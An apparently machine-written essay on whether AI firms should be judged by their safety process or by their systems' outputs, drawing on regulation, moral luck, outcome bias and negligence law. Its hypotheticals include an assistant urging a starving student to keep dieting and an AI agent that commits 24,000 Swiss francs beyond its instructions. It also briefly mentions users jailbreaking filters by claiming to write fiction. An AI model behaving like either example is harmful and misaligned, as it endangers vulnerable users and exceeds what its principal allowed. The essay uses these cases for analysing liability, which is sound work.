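# Judging AI systems by their design process or by their outputs

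## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its design process or by its outputs?

Generative artificial intelligence, such as ChatGPT, is software that learns patterns from a large body of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or other content. People disagree about how to judge such a system, and the firm behind it, when something goes wrong or might go wrong. A process standard is a rule based on how the firm worked: whether it assessed the risks, tested the system, put people in charge of safety, kept records and watched for problems after release. An output standard is a rule based on the material the system produces and the harm it does, regardless of how the firm worked. Legislatures and courts have used both.

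### One system, many outputs

The disagreement is sharper for generative AI than for older software because nobody can list in advance what it will produce. An AI system that flags tumours on scans, by contrast, has a single job. Its developers train it on scans with known answers and then test it on other such scans. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this gives evaluators a clear target and a bounded set of inputs, and that other evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result.

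The training procedure that Wang and colleagues describe hides random words in lines of text, and a language model learns to fill in the blanks. Few people want this done for its own sake, but in getting good at it the model builds an internal representation of how words relate. It can then use that representation to draft a contract, write a children's story or debug a program, though its developers may not have trained it for any of these tasks.

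The outputs of such a model also depend on its users. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare it to a Swiss army knife, whose uses are limited only by the owner's imagination, and note that a slight change in the prompt (the user's instruction) brings a different response. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that even identical prompts can bring different responses. They call settings like this "open-ended domains", where there are so many possible situations that developers typically can't anticipate and test them all.

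### Four things one might judge

Coglianese and Crum mention a restaurant that uses a language model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. This seems harmless, but then the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, and a wrong answer could kill someone. If we follow the case a little further, a critic might object to four separate things in it.

One thing to judge is the developer's conduct, including whether anyone at the firm that built the assistant thought about diners with nut allergies, tested it on such questions before the launch, or read the complaints afterwards.

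Another is the system itself, its design and its capability. A system's capability is what people can get it to produce, whether or not anyone has done so yet. If the right phrasing would lead the assistant to answer that a satay sauce contains no peanuts, it has that capability on the day of its release, even if no diner has asked. Some safeguards, the technical or organisational measures meant to stop a system producing harmful outputs, are also part of the system. A filter that catches every question about allergies and sends it to a waiter is a feature of the system, while a rule that a second employee must check each menu update belongs more to the firm's conduct.

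The particular output is the assistant telling one diner on a Friday evening that the sauce is safe. The harm occurs if the diner eats the sauce and ends up in hospital.

The same output can harm one person and not another. A false answer about allergens does no damage if the diner has no allergy or also asks the waiter. In Coglianese and Crum's legal example, an accomplished lawyer should notice when a model invents a court case, but a prisoner arguing without a lawyer probably won't, so the same error can inconvenience the lawyer and seriously harm the prisoner. A system may also have a capability that goes unused for years.

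A process standard applies to the firm's conduct, and an output standard applies to the system's outputs and the harm they do. The system itself doesn't fit neatly under either standard, since one can assess it by asking how much care the firm took over it or by prompting it and examining the responses. Some writers want rules that apply directly to the system. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* contrasts rules on content, such as removing or labelling a post, with rules on what a system can do, and argues for the latter after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised fake images of real people.

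### Two meanings of "design"

The phrase "judge a system by its design" is ambiguous, because "design" can mean both the work of designing a system and the features of the finished system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into stages in which people collect and clean the data, train a model on it, refine the model, combine it with other components, release the product and monitor it in use. In the report's example of a finished system, ChatGPT joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access.

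Writers on regulation mostly use "design" to mean a product's features. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a "design standard" with a rule that every new car carry a specific type of catalytic converter. An inspector could enforce that rule by looking under the car, without learning anything about how the manufacturer runs its engineering department. Product lawyers use the word the same way in the term "design defect", which means a flaw in the conception of a product that every copy shares and that makes it unreasonably dangerous. But someone who calls for a responsible design process is referring to the work of designing the product.

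The difference matters because a good process and a good product don't always go together. A start-up that does no safety work might still sell a fairly safe assistant because it built on another company's model and inherited that company's safeguards. A diligent firm might ship a product with a serious flaw. Coglianese and Crum give a technical reason to expect some of this mismatch. Tuning a neural network can be so complex that developers cannot make exactly the same model twice, even if they hold every factor constant. If that's right, the same process can produce different systems, so an auditor who has reviewed a firm's process may still not know how its product behaves.

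### Four kinds of rule

Regulators of tankers, medicine bottles and meat plants faced the same choice long before generative AI, and their rules take four main forms.

The bluntest form of rule prescribes the design. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required ships carrying oil in bulk in American waters to have a double hull, with exceptions for some smaller vessels and barges. Most older single-hulled ships had until 2010 at the latest to comply. Under such a rule, regulators judge a ship by its features, however conscientious the shipyard was, and the rule applies before any oil reaches the sea. For AI, the equivalent would be a rule on which algorithms or training methods a developer may use. Coglianese and Crum think this is infeasible for general-purpose models, because the regulator would have to foresee what all the users will do with them.

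A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the means open. The American rules on child-resistant containers are an example. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* forbids the responsible commission to prescribe specific packaging designs. Instead, the package has to pass a test. Montgomery and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, divide a performance standard into a requirement, a measurable criterion and a test. Here, the requirement is that children under five have significant difficulty getting at the contents while normal adults do not. The criterion, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), is effectiveness of at least 85 percent before anyone shows the children how to open the package and at least 80 percent afterwards. The test is a set method for measuring those percentages.

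The definition of child-resistant packaging allows for the fact that some children will open it. The standard is a test of the product's capability, based on a sample of its behaviour before any harm occurs. One child opening a bottle at home does not show that the manufacturer broke the rule. An AI version might set a maximum share of bad answers to a fixed set of prompts.

The boundary between these two forms is less firm than it looks. Montgomery and colleagues quote a 1988 remark by an American court that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from one requiring lights. They find the remark a little unimaginative, because infrared equipment might one day let drivers see in the dark more cheaply than lights do.

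Management-based regulation requires a firm to find and control its own risks but lets it choose the measures. Food safety is one of the cases in Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry processors to adopt a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its process from the moment the food arrives and identifies what could go wrong at every stage. It then picks the points at which it can control those hazards, sets a limit for each point, checks the limits on its own schedule and corrects any breach. Government inspectors can review the plan and the records. Regulators mainly judge the firm's conduct, and they do so before anyone falls ill.

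Coglianese and Menzies, in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), stress that management rules do not require a firm to show that the risk of major incidents has actually fallen. In practice, however, regulations mix requirements for management with requirements for results. A meat plant with a satisfactory plan still violates the American regulation if it ships contaminated food. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a study of safety rules in hazardous industries, notes that some professionals also mix the labels, calling management rules "performance-based" although such rules set no level of performance.

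The last form is liability, which makes someone pay after harm has occurred. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, made offshore operators bear financial consequences for their spills, in addition to requiring double hulls. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it caused however much care it took, so the court mainly judges the harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, usually against harm of a kind it could have foreseen, so the court starts from the harm and works back to the firm's conduct. Both kinds of liability can also influence conduct before any harm occurs. The National Academies give the example of wet-floor signs, which no inspector needs to order if the building's owner worries about paying for a fall.

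### Firm A and firm B

Suppose two firms sell restaurant assistants like the one above. Firm A ranked wrong answers about allergens among its top risks. It tried thousands of questions, fixed the failures it found, added a filter and paid people to read complaints. Then a diner phrased a question in a way nobody had tried, the filter missed it, and the assistant wrongly said the sauce had no peanuts. The diner went to hospital. Firm B connected a model to a menu and started selling. It has tested nothing, and so far nobody has been harmed.

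Add a careful firm with no accident and a careless firm with one, and there are four cases.

| | The system has done harm | The system has done no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| The firm took care | Firm A: passes under a process standard, fails under an output standard | Passes under both |
| The firm took no care | Fails under both | Firm B: fails under a process standard, passes (so far) under an output standard |

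Under a process standard, firm A did what one could reasonably ask of it, while firm B is already at fault and a regulator could fine it now. An output standard that goes by results to date reverses these verdicts, because firm A's product put a diner in hospital and firm B's has no recorded harm. Both pairs of verdicts are uncomfortable. It is hard to tell the diner that nothing was wrong with firm A's product, and hard to give firm B credit when its one merit is that no customer with an allergy has yet asked a question that led to harm.

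The verdict in the two remaining cells is the same under either standard, so the choice of standard matters only for firms like A and B. If such firms were rare, the choice would matter little. They may well be fairly rare when a product has one known use, because careful makers can check most of what it will do. Generative AI should lead to more firms like A, because a careful firm cannot try every question, and more like B, because a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until a user happens to find it.

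A false answer about peanuts was foreseeable for both firms, so it also doesn't help to say that a firm should be held responsible for foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable developer would have anticipated when making its decisions. Firm A foresaw the false answer and guarded against it imperfectly, while firm B should have foreseen it and has so far avoided it by luck.

The two careless firms in the table violate management-based regulation, and the two whose systems did harm are liable under strict liability. Only the firm that was careless and whose system did harm is liable for negligence. Firm A is not liable for negligence because it took care, and firm B is not because there is no victim to bring a suit.

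A performance standard is harder to classify as judging process or outputs. If a regulator had asked both assistants a few hundred allergen questions before they went on sale, firm A's would probably have passed with a small error rate and firm B's would probably have failed. These verdicts match those of the process standard, but the regulator would have reached them by looking only at outputs. The test's usefulness depends on whether it can cover what diners will ask, and no tester had thought of the question that put firm A's customer in hospital.

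## Does blame depend on the care taken or on what happened?

Philosophers have mostly debated this question under the name "moral luck". *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) traces the modern debate to a 1976 symposium between Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams. Williams coined the phrase, though Adam Smith had anticipated the problem in 1759.

### Two careless drivers

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will regret only the missed inspection. Suppose two drivers are equally careless in this way, but only one kills a child. Neither could control whether a child ran into the road, yet most people blame the driver who killed the child far more than the other. The law makes a similar distinction. A drunk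 driver who swerves onto an empty pavement commits a much less serious offence than one who swerves into pedestrians.

The argument for blaming the drivers equally starts from the Control Principle. *Moral Luck* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes this as the principle that we can fairly judge people for something only to the extent that it was within their control. It follows that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in things that neither could control. The principle fits how people ordinarily react. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. By the same reasoning, the drivers deserve equal blame, because both neglected their brakes and neither controlled the child's movements.

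But it is hard to give up the intuition that blame depends partly on what happened. Nagel's best example is a parent who has left a baby in the bath with the water running. While running back upstairs, the parent knows that if the baby has drowned, he has done something awful, and if it hasn't, he has merely been careless. He can make this judgment before he learns the outcome, so the harsher verdict can't just be a reaction to bad news. Nagel suggests that people's blame for negligence is roughly the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result.

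On that formula, someone with no fault gets no blame, however terrible the result. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would still feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and might want to make amends. We would think less of him if he felt no such regret. Firm A, the careful seller whose restaurant assistant sent a diner to hospital, is in this driver's position, while careless firm B is like a driver with bad brakes who has not yet hit anyone.

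Nagel thought that anyone who accepts the Control Principle can't apply it only to results, because luck also affects the situations people face and the characters they bring to them. His example is an officer in a concentration camp who might have led a harmless life if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. A developer may also be careful by luck, because a rival had a scandal the year before or because it happened to hire a good tester. So judging firms by their care removes only one kind of luck from the verdict. Nagel thought the problem had no satisfactory solution.

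### What luck might change

In one reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy they are). The driver who killed the child is responsible for more than the other driver, because he caused a death, but he is no more blameworthy. Susan Wolf adds that taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires, is a virtue, and she compares it to generosity.

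On this combined view, luck changes what the driver owes to others but not how bad he is. He owes the family an apology, help and probably money, while the other driver has no victim to compensate. The view is attractive for dealing with firms because a regulator could fine two equally careless developers the same amount, and a court could still order only one of them to pay compensation. Some criminal law already takes this approach to punishment. For at least some offences, the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft code, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime.

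Michael Moore thinks that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. In his view, this best explains why people feel more guilt when they cause harm and more resentment towards those who do. Other critics of Wolf say that we judge the unlucky driver to be worse, as well as wanting him to blame himself more.

But some of that judgement may be an inference about the driver's care. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who compared two agents who differed only in how things turned out tended to call them equally blameworthy. When each participant read only one of the stories, those who read the one with the worse outcome blamed the agent more. Nearly all of this difference came from their belief that the agent had been more negligent. This is fairly strong evidence that, for many people, harm matters because they take it as a sign of carelessness. It weakens Moore's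 appeal to ordinary reactions, though it doesn't prove that people are right to ignore luck once they know the facts.

### The doctor and the three drugs

A person can do the wrong thing without being to blame for it, so whether the act itself was wrong is a separate question. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, disagree about which consequences count. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) states the standard objective version, on which the right action is the one that has the best consequences. On the rival view, the right action is the one with the best prospects, given what the agent could know at the time.

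The usual test case comes from Frank Jackson, who published it in 1991, although Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, also credits an earlier version by Donald Regan. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a "minor but not trivial skin complaint" (Jackson, quoted in Mason, *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*). She has three drugs. One will relieve the complaint without fully curing it. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

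Zimmerman later attached payoffs to a case like this, which Littlejohn, in *Living with Uncertainty*, reports. A partial cure is worth 40, a complete cure 50, and death −100. If each of the two risky drugs is equally likely to be the cure, picking one of them has an expected value of

½ × 50 + ½ × (−100) = −25,

compared with a certain 40 for the safe drug. With these numbers, Jill would have to be more than 93 percent sure which drug was the cure before the gamble was worth taking.

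Jill should obviously give the safe drug, but on the objective view this would be wrong, because one of the other two drugs would certainly have a better result. In the simpler case where a doctor follows misleading evidence and the patient dies, objectivists have a good reply, which is that she did the wrong thing but has an excuse. That reply doesn't work for Jill, because she isn't mistaken about anything. She knows that the safe drug is not the best one and gives it anyway. Some objectivists accept this odd conclusion. According to Mason (2017), Fred Feldman held that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best.

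Littlejohn is more sympathetic to the objectivists than most readers of the case will be. Suppose a colleague who knows which drug cures tells Jill, "You should give drug A." The colleague seems to be both telling the truth and disagreeing with Jill, which is hard to explain if "should" refers only to Jill's own evidence. Littlejohn also suggests that Jill might be obliged to give the safe drug on the condition that she can't find out more.

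Outsiders often learn things about an AI system that its developer didn't know at release. They can then correctly say that the developer should have shipped a different version, but it doesn't follow that the developer decided badly.

Anyone who judges decisions by their prospects must also say whose estimate of those prospects counts. Littlejohn imagines a father who picks the less protective of two vaccines for his daughter because he thinks a risk of infection will deter her from premarital sex. He chose well by his own standards, but that hardly settles whether he chose well. Mason answers this problem by requiring that the decision-maker's beliefs, probability estimates and understanding of value be reasonable. The legal idea of foreseeable harm similarly depends on what a reasonable developer would foresee, so a firm can't escape criticism by never having thought about allergies.

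Zimmerman's conclusion about victims is harder to accept. He holds that people have a right that others not impose risks on them, but no separate right that others not harm them. Littlejohn notes that this seems to imply that someone who causes harm owes compensation only if the act was risky from their own point of view. Firm A's diner would then receive no compensation. One can avoid this result by accepting Wolf's view that a person may owe repair without having done anything wrong. Strict liability applies a similar idea in law.

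### Harm that someone intends and harm that someone foresees

Both drivers and Jill were trying to avoid harm. Many philosophers think it makes a large difference if someone aims at harm. In the standard illustration, one bomber pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Another bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians next door. According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, the second pilot's act may be permissible and the first pilot's is not. The second pilot foresees the deaths but doesn't use them as a means, and destroying the factory may be important enough to justify them.

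Most developers of general-purpose AI resemble the second pilot because they foresee harm without intending it. A company that releases a general assistant to millions of people, knowing that a few of them will use it for fraud, doesn't intend the fraud as a criminal who builds a model to write fraudulent emails does. The company therefore escapes the harshest kind of blame, but the doctrine still requires a benefit large enough to justify the foreseen harm. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), added that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee and accept some sacrifice in doing so. For a developer, that might mean delaying a launch or adding a filter that annoys honest users.

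T. M. Scanlon objected in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions usually show how they were reasoning, and much less often whether the act was permissible. If he is right, a regulator deciding whether to allow a release should consider its expected harm and the alternatives, and leave the company's motives until someone has to decide on punishment. This seems right for most AI releases, because a safeguard that stops fraud is worth having whether the developer wanted the fraud, foresaw it or carelessly failed to think of it.

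### When is there a right answer to check?

The arguments so far assume that we can recognise a bad result. A child's death or a diner's hospitalisation is clearly bad, but some of what a chatbot writes is harder to judge. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice, which help to show where an output standard has something to measure.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, the group can let one person cut and make that person take the last slice. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, but no procedure reliably meets it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he is guilty, but even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict. Pure procedural justice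 has no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the money ends up fairly distributed whoever wins it.

A few AI outputs come close to the cake example. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm each step, so readers don't need to consider how the model's developer behaved. Answers about allergens are more like a trial. The sauce has definite ingredients, but no amount of testing guarantees that the assistant will always report them correctly. A careful process makes the right answer more likely, but a wrong answer is still an error, just as convicting an innocent person is an error even after a fair trial.

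Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the country should raise its retirement age. There is no agreed answer to compare the response with. A critic can still ask how the developer settled its policy on such questions, whether the people who rated the model's answers all had similar politics, and whether the developer applied the same rules to the left and the right. The critic might also swap the parties' names in a prompt and see if the tone changes. This checks whether the outputs are consistent, but it can't show that any one of them is correct.

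Procedure is the sole standard for judging a political answer only where reasonable people disagree and no further fact would settle the question. The date of an election and a candidate's voting record are facts. Rawls classed lawmaking under a just constitution as imperfect procedural justice, because a fairly elected legislature can still pass an unjust law. Likewise, an answer that defended slavery would be bad even if a perfectly balanced panel had approved the policy behind it. Even where procedure is the only standard, Rawls insisted that people must actually carry out a fair procedure for its result to count as fair. A developer that never convened a balanced panel can't defend a slanted answer by arguing that such a panel would have approved it.

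### How results distort judgements of care

Most practical questions have an independent standard, and the people who judge a developer's care usually already know the outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether this knowledge affects how people rate a decision.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died,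 although the decision and the odds were identical.

Four more experiments closed off other explanations.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | Ratings 0.70 higher (scale −3 to 3) |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | Ratings 3.50 to 4.97 higher, depending on the type of case (scale −30 to 30) |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between monetary gambles | Ratings 9.91 higher (scale −30 to 30) |
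| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and the physician's future competence | Decision ratings 2.90 higher (scale −30 to 30), competence 3.41 higher (scale 0 to 100) |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

Baron and Hershey turned to gambles because the doctor in the medical cases could have known more than the story mentioned, in which case a death would be evidence of a poor decision. They told participants that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the gambler knew nothing they didn't, but the effect remained. In the last experiment, no participant saw both a winning and a losing version, so nobody could guess the purpose by comparing them.

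Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes ought to count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but those seven had still judged decisions partly by their outcomes.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, who each saw one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a bigger gap than in the original. But far fewer of these participants, only 44, said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher. The effect is therefore well supported, at least for this scenario, but the claim that people recognise it as a mistake is based on few participants.

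Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the judge can't see what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders are often in that position with AI developers, so a string of harmful answers is a good reason to open an investigation. Once investigators have the test results and internal emails, the harm should have little further influence on their view of the firm's care, but these experiments suggest that it will still influence them considerably. Hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, can make this worse.

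### Does it help to judge people on process?

The way people expect to be judged also affects how they work. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and which cares more about accuracy and how they reached a decision than about a particular result. People who answer only for results tend to become defensive. For example, they may put more money into a failing project to try to justify their earlier choice.

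Lewis and Simmons (2020) found in *Prospective Outcome Bias* that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people expect others to judge them by the outcome. Someone who will probably fail anyway would then expect little credit for slightly improving their odds. If developers reason like this, those with the most dangerous products may have the weakest motive to make modest improvements.

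Later tests were less favourable to process. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga reported in 2011 that process accountability improved people's judgements on simple tasks, where each clue adds separately to the answer, but had no advantage on complex tasks, where the clues interact. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared more useful knowledge than those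 who answered only for their accuracy.

Forecasters in a tournament learn fairly quickly whether they were right, and they get many chances to adjust. Developers get similar feedback on common errors, such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy, and for those errors it probably makes sense to judge developers by their results. But a developer could go years without a rare disaster and learn very little about whether its precautions work, so Lerner and Tetlock's case for judging process seems stronger for such disasters.

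### Is there anyone to blame?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias denied an assumption behind all of this, that somebody had enough control over the machine to deserve blame when it went wrong. He argued that people can fairly blame someone for a machine's behaviour only if that person knew enough about how it would behave and could control it. With an ordinary machine, this is usually the operator or, if the operator followed the manual, the manufacturer. But nobody writes out the rules that a learning machine follows, and the machine may go on changing them in use, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

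The most direct reply is that blame doesn't require predicting the exact event. A dog owner can't say which visitor her dog will bite, but she knows that it bites and she chose to leave the gate open. The developer of a restaurant assistant likewise can't predict which sentence will mislead a particular diner, but it can predict that some answers about allergens will be wrong. It also decides whether to release the product, what to filter and when to withdraw it. This reply works better for today's chatbots than for the machines that worried Matthias most, because developers usually train a language model before release and can test that version at length. A smaller gap remains for kinds of harm that no reasonable developer would have anticipated.

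Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that even a gap of that sort is not inevitable, because people decide who answers for a technology through law, contracts and professional norms, and they could refuse to accept machines for which nobody answers. This is true of the duties to explain and to compensate, which a legislature can assign to whomever it likes. It's less clear that anyone can assign guilt in the same way. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and an entirely new kind of harm occurred, a law could make the developer compensate the victim, but the developer would be no more at fault than Williams's lorry driver.

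John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), went further and argued that some gaps are welcome. Some decisions involve serious moral loss whichever way one chooses, and they are so painful that it can be a relief to hand them to a machine and blame nobody. That may be true when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, but it doesn't apply to the diner, who was harmed by an ordinary mistake that the developer could have foreseen.

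## When does harm from an AI system count as foreseeable?

In negligence law, harm is reasonably foreseeable if a sensible person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm at the time. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), developers probably owe more care than everyday users do, because developers are experts.

In a hypothetical case, a student who has almost stopped eating tells a company's meal-planning assistant that she fainted in class. The assistant praises her discipline and encourages her to continue, and two days later she is in hospital. The harm may have been foreseeable even though nobody at the company could have predicted that reply word for word.

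### The kind of harm

The leading case is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. Furnace oil from the ship spread across the water in Sydney and caught fire, damaging a dock. After hearing evidence from a distinguished scientist, the trial judge found that the shipping company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Even the dock's owners had argued at the trial that the spill must have been petrol, because it caught fire.

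Besides the fire, the spilled oil did minor damage by clogging the dock's slipways. Under a rule from a 1921 case, in which a falling board struck a spark and destroyed a ship, the company's carelessness in spilling the oil would have made it liable for every direct consequence, however surprising. The Privy Council rejected that rule. It held that a careless defendant is liable in negligence only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and that fire was not damage of that kind.

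The result can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on grass where children played. Two boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them, a 14-year-old, and left him paraplegic. According to E-lawresources, the Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen younger children falling through the rotten wood, but not older boys trying to mend the boat. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and being injured physically, and the boy won.

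The meal-planning case allows the same choice.

| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant will send this sentence to this student | No |
| The assistant will encourage a user with signs of an eating disorder to eat less | Yes, after some thought about who uses diet products |
| The assistant will give harmful advice to a distressed user | Yes |
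| The assistant will harm somebody somehow | Yes, but the same is true of almost any popular product |

A reasonable compromise is to describe the harm just specifically enough to suggest a test or a safeguard, because the narrowest description would excuse every developer and the broadest would excuse none. "Harmful advice to a distressed user" is specific enough, because a developer can write test conversations in which the user is distressed.

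*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) also takes a broad view of foreseeability. It argues that invented facts and citations are a foreseeable engineering risk because they can follow in a calculable way from a model's architecture and its input. Chatbots have already invented so many citations that one could reach the same conclusion without knowing the mechanism. The paper applies the point mainly to lawyers who file invented cases, so foreseeability can count against a user as well as a developer.

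Yao (2026) accepts in *Acting with AI* that broad foreseeability helps show that somebody owed a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide the fault. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Both the developer and the user could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, so a court would need some other way to decide how much each should pay.

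### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

A developer must also think about uses it never advertised. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

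Misuse in this sense does not have to be malicious. If the meal planner's instructions mention only family dinners, a man who asks it how to lose weight before a wedding is technically misusing it, although most people would call this an ordinary, foreseeable use. The company should also expect clearer misuse, such as a student hiding her illness to get a stricter diet. It could hardly expect two smugglers to hide coded messages in a shared shopping list. Under these definitions, a company cannot avoid responsibility by describing its product's purpose very narrowly.

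Some users deliberately get round a model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. A developer might argue that such a user broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated attempts, since otherwise developers could build weak safeguards and still use the defence. This fits the Privy Council's view that defendants should not escape liability for indirect damage if they could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. If a user can defeat a filter by claiming to be writing a novel, the developer should have foreseen that somebody would try.

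### Rane's presumption

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people are badly placed to foresee what an AI system will do. People can predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and many experiences. They apply the same habits to a chatbot that sounds human, but it often makes mistakes that no human would. Rane gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow. The paradox of the title is that developers could discover such failures with enough time and money, but have little incentive to look.

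Rane proposes that courts start by presuming that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict. Developers know that their systems will surprise people, so in Rane's view they must investigate how, and they can't use this unpredictability as an excuse or blame users for failing to foresee a problem. Courts would also presume that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harm to humans. The people who build or use a system could rebut either presumption with evidence.

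The best evidence would be independent tests on a representative sample of the system's real uses. Rane also wants developers to publish detailed analyses of how their models behave and fail, and to let outsiders check the data and code, in confidence if necessary. Each new use of a model would need a new review.

A court would then ask whether the developer tested for known problems such as bias, whether the tests resembled real use, whether anyone removed unpleasant results, and who supplied the test data. It would also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm and whether a human could override it.

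Suppose the meal-planning company ran 5,000 test conversations about recipes, budgets and allergies before the launch, and nearly all went well. The student's lawyers find that one in fifty users in an early trial talked about losing weight fast, but none of the test conversations covered that subject. They also find that an engineer left two alarming transcripts out of the safety report as "off-topic", and that nobody at the company could intervene in a conversation. The company fails on three of Rane's questions, and the 5,000 tests don't help it much because they covered the wrong subjects.

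The framework's answer is less clear if the company was careful. Suppose it had asked an eating-disorder clinic to test the assistant, published the finding that 1 percent of replies were still harmful, and then launched. Rane wants disclosure to protect a company like this. In an ordinary negligence case, though, the 1 percent figure would be good evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Rane suggests that a self-driving car company might become less responsible for accidents by sharing its test data, because the danger would then be more foreseeable to others. That could be fair to a city deciding where to allow the cars, but it's hard to see why the shared data should count against a pedestrian who never read it. Rane's proposal seems more useful for deciding who must produce evidence than who should win.

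Rane's claim that the makers of the main closed systems publish no such testing is too strong. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI relies on a safety scorecard that it releases publicly. However, OpenAI produces that scorecard itself, and Rane wants independent testing.

### What each standard does with foreseeability

Under a process standard, a company must look for the foreseeable risks and deal with them. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act in this way. Providers have to think ahead about the misuse they could reasonably expect, and their precautions have to keep up with the state of the art. A meal-planning company that never considered eating disorders would fail such a standard.

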